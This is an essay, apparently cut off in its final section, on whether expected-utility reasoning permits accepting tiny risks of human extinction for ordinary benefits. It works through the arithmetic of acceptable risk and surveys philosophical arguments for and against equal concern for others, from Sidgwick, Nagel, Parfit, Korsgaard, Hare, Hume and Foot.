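# Rationality, concern for others, and the acceptance of small risks of ending life

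## What is being decided, and the basic terms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Under its standard rule, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. People use this rule in insurance, medicine and public policy without much controversy. The rule is harder to accept when one possible outcome is the end of all life, because it makes no exception for that outcome. The question is whether a rational agent may accept a tiny chance of ending all life in return for an ordinary benefit and, if so, how large that chance may be.

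In a 2009 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Phil Goetz argued that rational agents will accept small risks of ending life, and that life will eventually end as a result. He was worried about a society whose members each choose correctly by their own standards, not about anyone rationally deciding to exterminate life. He argued that each gamble is worth taking for the people who face it, because the benefit outweighs a tiny chance of losing the few decades they have left. New technology keeps creating such gambles, and people who keep taking them will eventually lose one, even if none of their decisions was a mistake.

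Goetz opened with the first atomic test, but he thought his argument also held for ordinary desires in peacetime. People accept some chance that a warming climate will bring down much of civilization in exchange for living more comfortably now. They let physicists keep working, at some risk that one of them finds a way to destroy the planet, in exchange for better video games and smaller music players. By his figures, life might last tens of millions of years if people keep accepting such risks, and far less if technological change accelerates. He thought more careful reasoning would not help, because people's reasoning is already sound.

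### The ways out that Goetz considered

He went through six possible escapes and found none that he trusted.

1. Life spreads to other planets and stars faster than destruction can follow. Goetz replied that one disaster can set off another (a disease travels, a weapon used on one planet invites retaliation on a second), and that the speed of light limits escape while the pace of events can keep accelerating. Readers objected to the weapons he imagined, such as an exploding black hole at the center of the galaxy, and Goetz admitted that the example was loose.
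2. Technology settles into a state in which defense reliably beats attack. Goetz doubted that any defense could fail less than once in a million times. A reader pointed out that it need not be that good: if a danger has a three-in-a-million chance of ending life each century, a defense that fails one time in three already brings the figure down to one in a million.
3. People stop having conflicts. Goetz expected evolution to favor those who do not, and desires produce the same risks in peacetime anyway.
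4. Rational agents care about other people, and so refuse the gamble. Goetz answered that the other people receive the benefit too, so that adding up everyone's utility changes nothing. He also claimed that even the most moral people do not really count benefits to others, a view he later said he had given up, and that selfish agents would outcompete unselfish ones. A reader objected that evolution rewards surviving offspring, which selfishness need not promote.
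5. Rational agents with very long lives protect the future for their own sake. They have more time to lose, Goetz agreed, but also more time in which to enjoy the benefit. He thought it more important that they will give less weight to what is far off. He suspected that this escape could be made to work and said he had not yet seen how.
6. A single benevolent power takes control of everything. Goetz declined to analyze this one at length and was reluctant to put his faith in it.

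Whether life can outrun its weapons, or defense can beat attack, depends on physics and engineering. Concern for others and long life are different because they change the agent who makes the choice, and their effect can be calculated. One of Goetz's replies to both is that whatever enlarges the loss (more people, more years) enlarges the gain by the same factor, so the factor cancels. This is true of only some gains, and much of the answer depends on the kind of gain.

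### What the axioms require

The usual case for the standard rule rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

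The third axiom, continuity, matters most for extinction. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C, with neither outcome certain, is exactly as good to the agent as getting B for sure. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and nothing to a coin flip between coffee and nothing.

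An agent whose preferences satisfy all four, whatever those preferences are about, behaves as if it had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

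If A is life with some small improvement, B is life as it is, and C is extinction, then continuity implies part of Goetz's conclusion. An agent who prefers having the improvement, however trivial, will accept some risk of extinction above zero to get it. A person who refuses every such risk, no matter how small, violates the axiom. But the axioms don't fix the size of the risk. One agent might accept a risk of one in a hundred and another only one in a trillion trillion, and both would be equally rational by this standard.

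The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms constrain the structure of preferences but not their content, so a selfish person and an altruistic one can both satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this kind of theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which values are appropriate. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* makes the same point about choosing between saving one life for certain and taking a small chance of saving a thousand. Maximizing expected utility keeps a person's choices consistent, but the person still has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

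Not everyone accepts the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends rationally, but it faces four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Someone rejects the continuity axiom if they hold that extinction is worse than any finite loss, so that no ordinary benefit could compensate for any chance of it. This position is coherent but demanding, since almost everything people do has some remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

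### Utility and welfare

Much of the confusion around Goetz's essay comes from the everyday sense of "utility", which suggests usefulness or satisfaction. A person's welfare is how well life goes for that person. An agent's utility function can include things other than the agent's own welfare, and it may or may not include the welfare of others.

In a thought experiment from the same LessWrong discussions, someone offers to double all the happiness in the rest of a person's life. In exchange, five strangers in a distant country will die, and the person will forget having made the deal. Many people would refuse, even though accepting would make them happier and they would never feel guilty. They refuse because they care whether the strangers live, so a utility function that represents their preferences has to include the strangers' survival as well as their own happiness.

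One reader of Goetz's essay wrote that a mechanic in Des Moines whom he had never met had no place in his utility function, because nothing that happened to the man affected his own happiness. But he added that, other things equal, he would prefer the mechanic to be better off. By the definition above, that preference puts the mechanic in his utility function, though possibly with a very small weight.

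A self-regarding agent's utility depends only on its own welfare. An impartial agent gives equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, whoever has them. Most people fall between these extremes, giving heavy weight to themselves, their families and their friends, and a little to everyone else. Goetz treats the atomic scientists as self-regarding in remarking that they stood to lose "another 30 or so years of life". A reader objected that this left out their children and grandchildren.

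### The acceptable risk

Writers on catastrophe use the term existential risk for a risk either of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Extinction is the simpler of the two to calculate with. Call an agent's acceptable risk the highest probability of extinction at which, maximizing expected utility, it would still take a given gain. Write $U_{now}$ for the utility of carrying on as before, $U_{gain}$ for the utility of carrying on with the gain, and $U_{ext}$ for the utility of extinction. At a risk $r$ the gamble is worth taking as long as

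$$(1-r)\,U_{gain} + r\,U_{ext} \geq U_{now}.$$

Solving for the largest such $r$ gives

$$r^* = \frac{U_{gain}-U_{now}}{U_{gain}-U_{ext}}.$$

The highest acceptable risk is the value of the improvement divided by the difference in value between the improved future and extinction. We set the value of extinction at zero and assume that it would happen immediately, before anyone had enjoyed the gain.

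The improvement can take two forms. A lasting gain raises welfare by a fixed proportion $g$ for as long as anyone counted is alive, as a cure for a common chronic illness might. Utility rises from $U$ to $(1+g)U$, and the acceptable risk is $g/(1+g)$. A one-off gain adds a fixed amount of welfare $b$, however long the future lasts, as a good holiday might. If the remaining future is worth $L$, the acceptable risk is $b/(L+b)$.

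In the standard case, a self-regarding person has 40 years left, all of about the same quality, and utility is measured in years of that quality. The person is offered either a lasting gain of 1% or a one-off gain worth 0.4 of a year, which is nearly five months of ordinary life. Either gain raises utility from 40 to 40.4, so the acceptable risk is 0.4/40.4, or 0.99%.

Goetz put the break-even risk at exactly 1% and said that an expectation maximizer could not turn down a risk of 0.999%. Both figures are slightly too high because extinction also destroys the gain, so at a risk of 0.999% the gamble is worth 39.996 years, against a certain 40. The error does not affect his argument. On these assumptions, a purely self-regarding person should accept a nearly 1% chance of killing everyone in exchange for a life that is 1% better.

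The two offers have the same acceptable risk only because 0.4 is 1% of 40. The future's value $L$ appears in the formula for the one-off gain but not in the formula for the lasting gain. If the person has 80 years ahead instead, the acceptable risk for the one-off gain falls to 0.50%, while the figure for the lasting gain stays at 0.99%. Anything else that makes the future worth more has the same effect. This includes counting other people in that future, if they share in the lasting gain and the one-off gain stays the same size.

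### Where zero lies, and what 1% means

A percentage of utility is meaningless without a fixed zero point, just as calling one day 10% warmer than another is meaningless without a temperature scale. Setting extinction at zero is a harmless convention as long as the difference in utility between extinction and every other outcome stays the same. It is a mistake, however, to set the agent's own death at zero and then assume that extinction also has zero utility.

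If the person in the standard case still values the 40 remaining years at 40, but thinks extinction is worse than their own death alone by the equivalent of 360 years because everyone else dies too, then extinction has a value of −360. An improvement worth 0.4 that only this person enjoys raises the value of their life to 40.4, which is 400.4 above extinction. The acceptable risk therefore falls to 0.4/400.4, or about 0.10%. Setting extinction at zero instead leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but their life is then worth 400, so the same improvement is a gain of 0.1% rather than 1%.

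Goetz allowed an exception for agents who assign negative utility to the state after the universe is gone, and called the idea difficult but worth exploring. Conversely, people with worse prospects would accept larger risks. A person whose remaining life is worth only 4 good years would accept a 9% risk for the same gain of 0.4, and a person whose prospects are worse than extinction would accept any risk.

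Some readers protested that they would never risk the universe for a 1% improvement. Goetz replied that they were picturing 1% more pleasure, and that if they cared about the rest of the universe, their utility already included it. He was right, but his point also limits his argument. If extinction has a utility of zero, it is nearly a tautology that a 1% gain in utility justifies about a 1% risk of extinction. The tautology can't settle whether a better phone is a 1% gain or a millionth of that, because the answer depends on what else the agent cares about.

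Most people benefit less from an extra dollar the more dollars they have. Suppose a person's welfare each year grows with the logarithm of income and reaches zero, the point where living is no better than not living, at one twentieth of their current income. A permanent 1% raise then increases their welfare by about 0.33%, so the acceptable risk is also about 0.33%.

### Were the readers assuming diminishing returns?

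In the comments, Goetz tested his own reasoning with a deck in which half the cards double the player's utility for the rest of life and one in ten kills the player. If death counts as zero, a single draw has 1.4 times the expected utility of refusing. One reader could not think of any prize for which he would take such a draw. Others doubted that utility could keep doubling, since nearly every good thing brings diminishing returns. Goetz replied that utility already accounts for diminishing returns. Another commenter thought the whole dispute arose because people implicitly treat amounts of utility like amounts of money, which experiments show they do even when the instructions forbid it.

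He named no experiment, but Greene and Baron (2001) reported this pattern in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*. Their subjects judged the desirability of various distributions of money or life expectancy, and were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. The subjects also rated the utility of the individual outcomes, and those ratings showed diminishing returns too. When the researchers described the distributions by these utility ratings instead of dollars or years, subjects were again less sensitive to changes at the high end, to the same degree. In one experiment, subjects were averse to risk in utility as well as in money. Greene and Baron attributed this to people applying a sensible rule of thumb too broadly.

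Another commenter was less sure that anyone had made a mistake. He argued that if "utility" means the function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an offer to double it is by definition worth accepting, so the card game tests nothing. If it means how happy a person is or how good a life is, the axioms do not require anyone to maximize its expected value. A person may prefer 40 good years for certain to a gamble with a slightly higher average and still satisfy all four axioms. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) defend a related distinction for money, between how quickly extra money loses its value to a person and that person's attitude to risk itself. They treat these as independent sources of caution.

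This seems the better diagnosis, and it also applies to the standard case. The 0.99% figure depends on the assumption that the agent's utility is proportional to years of good life, which is not part of the theorem. If the agent's utility is instead the square root of those years, the acceptable risk for the same gain is 0.50%.

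## Arguments that reason requires equal concern for everyone

The person in the standard case accepts a 0.99% chance of killing everyone because they consider only their own welfare. The axioms of expected utility allow this, but many philosophers have thought that rationality also requires concern for others. If they are right, someone who takes that gamble for a private benefit is reasoning inconsistently as well as acting selfishly.

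These arguments are usually directed against rational egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only their own good. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so it could be true even if nobody is completely selfish. It is also more extreme than the ordinary opinion that people may put themselves and their families first. Refuting egoism would therefore not establish equal concern, and several of the arguments would at most refute egoism.

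### Sidgwick's axioms

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick (1907) looked for moral principles as secure as the axioms of mathematics. He required that such a principle be clear and precise, be really self-evident, conflict with no other truth, and have the agreement of experts. He found that most everyday moral rules did not meet these requirements. For example, he thought it may well be true that people ought to keep their promises, but that this rule needs a justification from somewhere else. He found three very abstract principles that did meet the requirements.

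Under his principle of justice, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it is wrong for A to treat B that way, unless their natures or circumstances differ in some relevant respect. He admitted that this settles very little by itself. His principle of prudence requires people to care equally about every part of their own lives. They have good reason to prefer a pleasure today to one next year if it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner.

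He reached the principle of benevolence by extending the same reasoning. The goods of different moments add up to one person's good on the whole, and the goods of different people add up to what he called universal good. The argument is then short:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as it can, and not only at one part of it.
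3. So each person ought to care about anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

Sidgwick did not expect people to spend equal effort on everybody, because most people can do the most good for a few others close to them, and looking after those few can serve the general good. He also thought that ordinary opinion supported him, since an ordinary person would say it is wrong to seek his own happiness when doing so sacrifices someone else's greater happiness and nobody else gains.

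The standard gamble raises nearly the same question if only the gambler gains. At a 0.99% risk, the gambler breaks even, while every other person with 40 years left loses about 0.4 years on average, so counting even one other person equally would make the gamble wrong.

But the argument works only on egoists who make claims about the universe, such as that their happiness is simply good or that nature designed them to seek it. Sidgwick could answer them that other people's happiness is just as large a part of the good. A more careful egoist claims only that she ought to aim at her own happiness, and makes no claim about what is good from any other point of view. Sidgwick conceded that nobody can prove her wrong if she holds that the difference between her happiness and another person's is all-important for her.

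In the last chapter of the book, Sidgwick also conceded that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he did not see how to prove that it should make no difference to a person's ultimate end. He believed that it is irrational for people to sacrifice their own happiness, but he also found benevolence self-evident. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

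The conflict between self-interest and duty would make no practical difference if doing one's duty were always in one's own interest. Sidgwick examined whether legal punishment, public opinion and conscience ensure that it is. He found no proof that they always do, and the more carefully he looked, the less likely it seemed. Extinction is an especially hard case because courts and public opinion can punish a person for risking it only if the world survives.

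G. E. Moore thought Sidgwick had conceded to egoists for no reason. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he called Sidgwick's conclusion absurd and complained that Sidgwick never defined "for him all-important". Moore argued that goodness cannot be private. If someone's happiness is worth pursuing, its existence must be good, so everyone has a reason to pursue it. He took egoists to believe that each person's happiness is the only good thing, which is a contradiction because different people's happiness cannot each be the only good thing.

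An egoist does not have to believe that. She can say instead that each person has a reason to promote their own happiness. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, points out that a reason of this form gives one person a reason to promote her happiness and another a reason to promote his, but gives neither a reason to promote the other's. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, and call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone. Agent-relative reasons are not contradictory, so Moore's objection fails, although this does not show that egoism is true.

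### Nagel's parallel between other times and other people

Thomas Nagel tried to show in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that no reason is merely agent-relative. He began with prudence, using the example of someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks. They have a reason to start lessons today, even if the prospect does not yet excite them. Nagel explained this by arguing that the present is only one time among others. A person who admitted that they would have a reason in six weeks, but did not think it gave them any reason to act now, would be treating the future as less real than the present.

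He thought that a selfish person makes the same mistake about other people:

1. Each person is one among many who are equally real.
2. So people can think about their own situation impersonally, as the situation of someone or other, leaving out which person they are.
3. Whatever they regard as a reason to act must keep its force when they think of it in this way.
4. If it keeps its force when the person could be anyone, it is a reason for everyone. Other people's reasons are therefore reasons for them too.

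The argument depends mostly on the third step. Nagel supported this step with the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" In Korsgaard's reconstruction, a man tormented by a stranger would resent it as well as dislike it, and in resenting it he would think that the stranger has a reason to stop. That reason is simply that the victim doesn't like it. But the victim is just some person or other to the stranger, so the victim must think that any person's torment gives other people a reason to stop it, including himself when he is the tormentor.

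An egoist can answer that she would want the torment to stop, and would do everything she could to stop it, without believing that her tormentor had any reason to stop. She would have to give up resentment, which is hard but not illogical. She can also think about herself impersonally and still believe that this person has reason to pursue her own happiness. She can accept that other people are real, and that they have minds, feel pain and have reasons of their own. She can reject the parallel between other times and other people, because the person who starts Italian lessons will be there in six weeks to use them, whereas nobody lives through another person's life.

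*The Possibility of Altruism* has persuaded few people. *Revisiting Nagel on altruism* (2005) argues that any argument of this kind must fail. Nagel retreated in two stages. In a postscript to the book, he claimed only that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart, and he allowed that the original reason might keep some force. An agent's own interests would then count on two grounds and everyone else's on only one, so this version falls short of equal concern.

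By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel had decided that some reasons have no neutral counterpart. A man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a good reason to climb it, but strangers have no reason to help him. Parents may care most about their own child without thinking that the child matters more than others do. He still held that suffering is bad for everyone, not just the sufferer, so even the mountaineer has some reason not to risk other people's lives.

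Korsgaard distinguishes two ways in which other people's reasons could be reasons for everyone, and the difference matters a great deal for extinction. On the first view, happiness is valuable wherever it occurs, whether or not anyone cares about it. Values can then be added up, so two people's happiness is better than one's. On the second view, which she prefers, people come to share one another's ends because of how they relate to one another. Everything good is then good for someone. Each person's happiness is good for that person, but the total is not good for anybody, so it is not a value.

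Someone who agrees with Korsgaard can accept that they owe every individual the same concern and still deny that eight billion deaths are eight billion times as bad as one. An impartial agent who maximizes expected utility has to add up welfare across people, and showing that people share reasons is not enough to justify this step. Sidgwick assumed that welfare could be added in this way when he built universal good out of individual goods.

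*The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas 2026), published in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to rescue Nagel's idea. Thomas thinks Nicholas Sturgeon's 1974 critique refuted Nagel's original argument but not the idea behind it. He imagines an omniscient being that has no identity of its own and controls everyone's actions. It knows exactly what it is like to be person A, including A's sense of being A, and what it is like to be person B, and it has no reason to favor either. Thomas claims that if the being then entered A's mind, it would learn nothing, because it already knew that A feels like A, and so it would gain no reason to favor A.

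This argument is ingenious, but the being probably does learn something. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis described two gods who know every fact about their world but don't know which of the two they are. Similarly, a hospital patient could know that patient A will have a painful operation tomorrow and patient B will not, and still badly want to know which patient she is.

The argument also has an earlier gap. Thomas stresses that the omniscient being treats A and B alike only because it has no reason to do otherwise. But a being with no reason to favor either of them may also have no reason to help either. He acknowledges that something like utilitarianism would follow only after adding the principle that decisions should promote people's interests, which an egoist would reject.

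### Parfit's attack from two sides

Sidgwick noticed that if it is fair for an egoist to ask why people should give up their happiness for someone else's greater happiness, it is also fair to ask why they should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. He did not pursue the point, but Parfit (1984) built an argument on it in *Reasons and Persons*.

His target was the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever will make their own lives go best as a whole. The theory is neutral between times, since next year counts as much as today, but it is partial between persons. Its two main rivals are more uniform. Neutralists count everyone's welfare at every time. Present-aim theorists hold that people have most reason to do what would best achieve whatever they care about now. Parfit argued that a self-interest theorist cannot hold off both:

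1. Either reasons can depend on who is acting, or they cannot.
2. If they cannot, the agent's own welfare has no special standing and the neutralist is right.
3. If they can, they can also depend on when the agent is acting, because "now" marks out a point of view in the same way as "I" does.
4. If reasons can depend on the time of action, people need not care equally about all parts of their lives.
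5. So the self-interest theory is false in either case.

Self-interest theorists usually reject the comparison between "I" and "now". A woman who goes to the dentist today is compensated because she benefits later, but she isn't compensated if she suffers for a stranger's benefit. This is the distinction between individuals that Sidgwick called real and fundamental. Parfit can reply that a benefit next year compensates the woman today only if she already has reason today to care about next year, which is the point in dispute. He also argued that what makes her the same person next year is a less deep fact than it seems. Even without that argument, he has shown that self-interest theorists need to explain why she has reason now to care about her future, which egoists rarely think needs explaining.

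The attack does not show which rival should replace the self-interest theory. It does mean that a person who cares about strangers is not irrational to refuse the gamble, even when refusing is worse for her. But a person who abandons the theory could also come to care less about her own future. Someone who cares only about the next four years would accept the same 9% risk as a person with only four good years left, provided that the one-off gain came within that time. Abandoning the self-interest theory may therefore make people more reckless.

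Parfit thought that some present aims are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but cares about it on every other day. This man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. An advocate of equal concern could try to show that the line between oneself and other people is just as arbitrary. That is much harder to believe, because most people can see why it matters to them who will feel a pain, while almost nobody can see why it should matter that the pain falls on a Tuesday.

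### Arguments from agency and consistency

Egoists can simply say that they don't share Sidgwick's intuitions. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and R. M. Hare wanted starting points that nobody could reject without ceasing to act or to make moral judgments. Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), is about anyone who acts at all:

1. An agent acts for some purpose, which it regards as good.
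2. It cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise it would accept that others may take them away.
4. Its only ground for claiming the right is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so it must grant every other agent the same right.

Most critics have attacked the move from needing something to having a right to it. An egoist who needs food will fight to get it, but she does not have to say that anyone else is obliged to let her have it. If she claims only that she must have food for her own purposes, consistency requires her to admit only that others must have it for their purposes. Each is free to ignore the others' claims. Jesse Kalin, who defended egoism in the 1960s, compared the situation to chess, where a player can see which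 move her opponent ought to make and hope that he misses it.

Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent who refuses to claim the right concedes that others are permitted to interfere with things she regards as necessary, and that no agent can concede this. But the egoist does not have to grant permission, because she can deny that any permissions or prohibitions apply to everyone and still be determined to stop people from interfering with her.

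Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would prove that everyone has a right to freedom and well-being, not that everyone's welfare counts equally. A person who ended all life would violate that right, but it is less clear whether someone who created a one-in-a-billion chance of ending all life would violate it. A right against all risk of death would forbid driving, so Gewirth's principle would need a threshold for acceptable risk, which his argument does not provide.

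Korsgaard gave her own version of the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a conception of who they are, such as a parent or a physicist, that makes some things worth doing. They need one only because they are human beings who have to act on reasons. Korsgaard concluded that anyone who takes any reason seriously must value their own humanity. She then argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private, so one person's humanity gives reasons to everyone else.

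The last step is open to the same objection as Gewirth's argument. The chess player understands her opponent's reasons but does not act on them, so a reason can be public enough to understand without being one that everyone shares. Korsgaard replied that people do hear each other's words as reasons. When someone calls out to a tormentor to stop, he hears more than noise and has to make an effort to ignore it. This describes most people well, but a tormentor who does not hear the words as a reason is not contradicting himself. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard had already asked why values that come from human relationships must extend to all of humanity, when friendships and local communities also give rise to them.

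Hare based his argument on the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he argued that people who say someone ought to do something are prescribing it for every similar case, whatever their own role in it. A creditor who thinks he ought to have his debtor jailed must also prescribe that his own creditor have him jailed. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he added that anyone who fully imagines being in another person's position, with that person's desires, acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen in that position. He concluded that people who do this for everyone affected will give everyone's preferences equal weight.

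Hare's test is unusually effective against gambles with extinction. If the person in the standard case says that it is all right to take the gamble, she has to allow it for everyone in her position. If a hundred people each take it once for private gain, the chance that anyone survives is about 37%. Even a completely selfish person cannot want that, because the other ninety-nine gambles risk her life without benefiting her.

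She can still avoid the conclusion in two ways. She can say that each of the hundred has reason to gamble, and that she has reason to stop the other ninety-nine. Or she can give up moral language. Hare accepted that an amoralist who makes no moral judgments is not inconsistent, and argued only that most people would be unwise to live that way. His claim about imagination is also doubtful, because a torturer may know exactly how his victim feels and use that knowledge to hurt him more.

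### Does evolution undermine egoism but not benevolence?

Some philosophers have tried to break Sidgwick's tie by asking where the competing intuitions come from. In 2006 Sharon Street posed a dilemma for the view that values are objective, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone believes about them. Natural selection has heavily influenced what people value. If it did not tend to favor true beliefs about value, most of these beliefs could be true only by luck. If it did, defenders of objective values must explain how the truth of these beliefs helped human ancestors survive. A simpler explanation is that some beliefs about value led our ancestors to leave more descendants, whether or not the beliefs were true. For example, creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants. Street concluded that values are not objective.

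de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, wanted to keep objective values and turn the evolutionary argument against egoism alone. They developed the case in their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*. In outline, it is this:

1. If evolution would have produced an intuition whether or not it was true, the intuition is not good evidence.
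2. Evolution explains why people favor themselves and their relatives.
3. Evolution does not explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. People reach that belief by using a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful and which also lets them do mathematics.
4. So egoism loses the intuitive support that Sidgwick gave it, and benevolence keeps its own.

Evolution probably does not explain egoism. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that natural selection plausibly produced a tendency to put oneself and one's family first. Egoism is the much stranger belief that nobody else's good matters at all except as a means, and people who lived by it would have done badly in the small, close-knit groups of early humans. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also attacks the evolutionary argument against egoism. Crisp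 (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, thinks that egoism withstands the argument at least as well as benevolence does. He adds that arithmetic was useful to human ancestors too, and nobody rejects 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason.

Kahane's main objection would work even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer were right about evolution. The principle of benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good alike, but it does not specify what anyone's good consists of. For that, people need further beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, which has as obvious an evolutionary explanation as almost any belief. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves benevolent people with nothing to promote.

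Defenders of benevolence could reply that careful reflection independently confirms that suffering is bad. They could also start from the conviction that it is bad and explain why evolution would have led people to the truth in this case. Kahane answers that believers in self-interest can make both replies too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated the problem and suggested that if every theory of welfare has an evolutionary explanation, none is worse off than its rivals. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. When they discover that they all believe in him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not go back to the disagreement.

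Kahane's argument is the stronger of the two, and it applies directly to extinction. Anyone who counts the end of all life as a terrible loss relies on the belief that suffering and early death are bad for people, and has therefore already accepted that a belief can have an evolutionary origin and still be reasonable.

Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism but now has doubts about self-interest, only partly because of evolution. He asks readers to imagine a choice between producing more happiness and less, with everything else the same. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to produce more. He then imagines a choice in which either he does better and an innocent stranger does worse, or the reverse. Here he finds it less clear that being the one who benefits gives him a reason.

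Crisp illustrates the difference with two planets. The inhabitants of one throw away happiness for nothing, and the inhabitants of the other are completely unselfish and give no weight to who benefits. He finds it more doubtful that the wasteful inhabitants are rational. Most people would probably agree, but the example shows only that a rational being can be unselfish. To show that the person in the standard case is mistaken, one would need to show that a rational being cannot be selfish. An egoist can also agree that waste is irrational, as long as she loses nothing by preventing it. Crisp recommends suspending judgment where equally competent philosophers disagree, as they do here.

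### Having a reason and acting on it

If one of these arguments does succeed, the person in the standard case has a reason to count everyone's welfare as much as her own, which is much more than consistency requires. She could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and accept the 0.99% risk while overlooking this reason. Goetz's claim about rational agents would still hold for agents who maximize expected utility, but it would no longer follow that they choose as they should.

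How much the reason matters would depend on its strength. Crisp holds that other reasons, such as those of justice or friendship, can outweigh the reason to promote overall happiness. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow Sidgwick in equating what ethics requires with what a person has decisive reason to do, partly because it would be strange for the two to differ. Hooker, in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, grants that this has some plausibility. If the two can differ, morality might require the person to refuse the gamble even though her strongest reasons, all things considered, favored taking it.

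She might also agree with every step of the argument and still take the gamble, as many smokers agree that they ought to stop but keep smoking. Followers of David Hume would say that she never had this reason to refuse, because reasons depend on what a person wants, while believers in objective reasons would say that she had it and ignored it. Both would predict the same choice, because the risk she accepts depends on how much weight her utility function actually gives other people, and she can accept a proof that they deserve more weight without giving it to them.

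## Arguments that concern for others must come from an agent's preferences

David Hume would have expected every proof of equal concern to fail, because he thought that people cannot work out what to want by reasoning alone. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that people can use reasoning only to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the total would not move him to act if he had no interest in paying. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who cares about neither.

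Hume concluded that reasoning cannot oppose a desire, since only another desire can do that. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chose means that would not achieve the end. A person who made neither mistake, he thought, would not be unreasonable to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

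In the next two sentences, which are less famous, Hume adds that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight unease, or to prefer a smaller good for oneself to a greater one. His argument therefore gives selfishness no more support than benevolence. He also explained why people think reason commands them to care about others. Benevolence, kindness to children and the love of life are often calm feelings, and people mistake a calm feeling for a conclusion of reasoning.

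Hume could criticize the person in the standard case for underestimating the risk or expecting too much from the gain, but not for caring only about her own 40 years. He claimed that a passion, like being over five feet tall, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. This part of his argument is weak, because a wish to save strangers is plainly about the strangers. Hume's followers usually say instead that beliefs are meant to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to fit them. This explains why a desire can't be false, but it doesn't prove that a desire can't be irrational in some other way. Parfit, for example, thought it would be irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

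### Foot and Williams

Kant thought Hume was wrong, at least about morality. Advice to take a certain train applies only to people who want to go where the train goes. Kant called this kind of instruction a hypothetical imperative. He called moral requirements categorical imperatives because they apply to people whatever they want. People who learn that a man doesn't care about his neighbors still say that he ought not to endanger them.

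Philippa Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, replied that rules of etiquette apply in the same way. People should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. If a club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, he does not take it back because the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet few people think that etiquette gives a reason to act to someone who doesn't care about it. So showing that moral rules apply to everyone does not establish that everyone has a reason to follow them. Foot suspected that morality seems inescapable because people teach it so strictly. Someone who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", because irrational actions are those that defeat the agent's own purposes.

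Critics found this alarming, since it leaves nothing to say to a person who does not care. Foot answered that many people care about the suffering of others, apart from any thought of duty, and want to relieve it for its own sake. During the siege of Leningrad, citizens were protected against defection only because their fellow citizens happened to be loyal, and this did not trouble them. She suggested that moral people might think of themselves as volunteers. This is reassuring about a siege, where a few deserters make little difference, but less so about extinction, if a single indifferent person could cause it.

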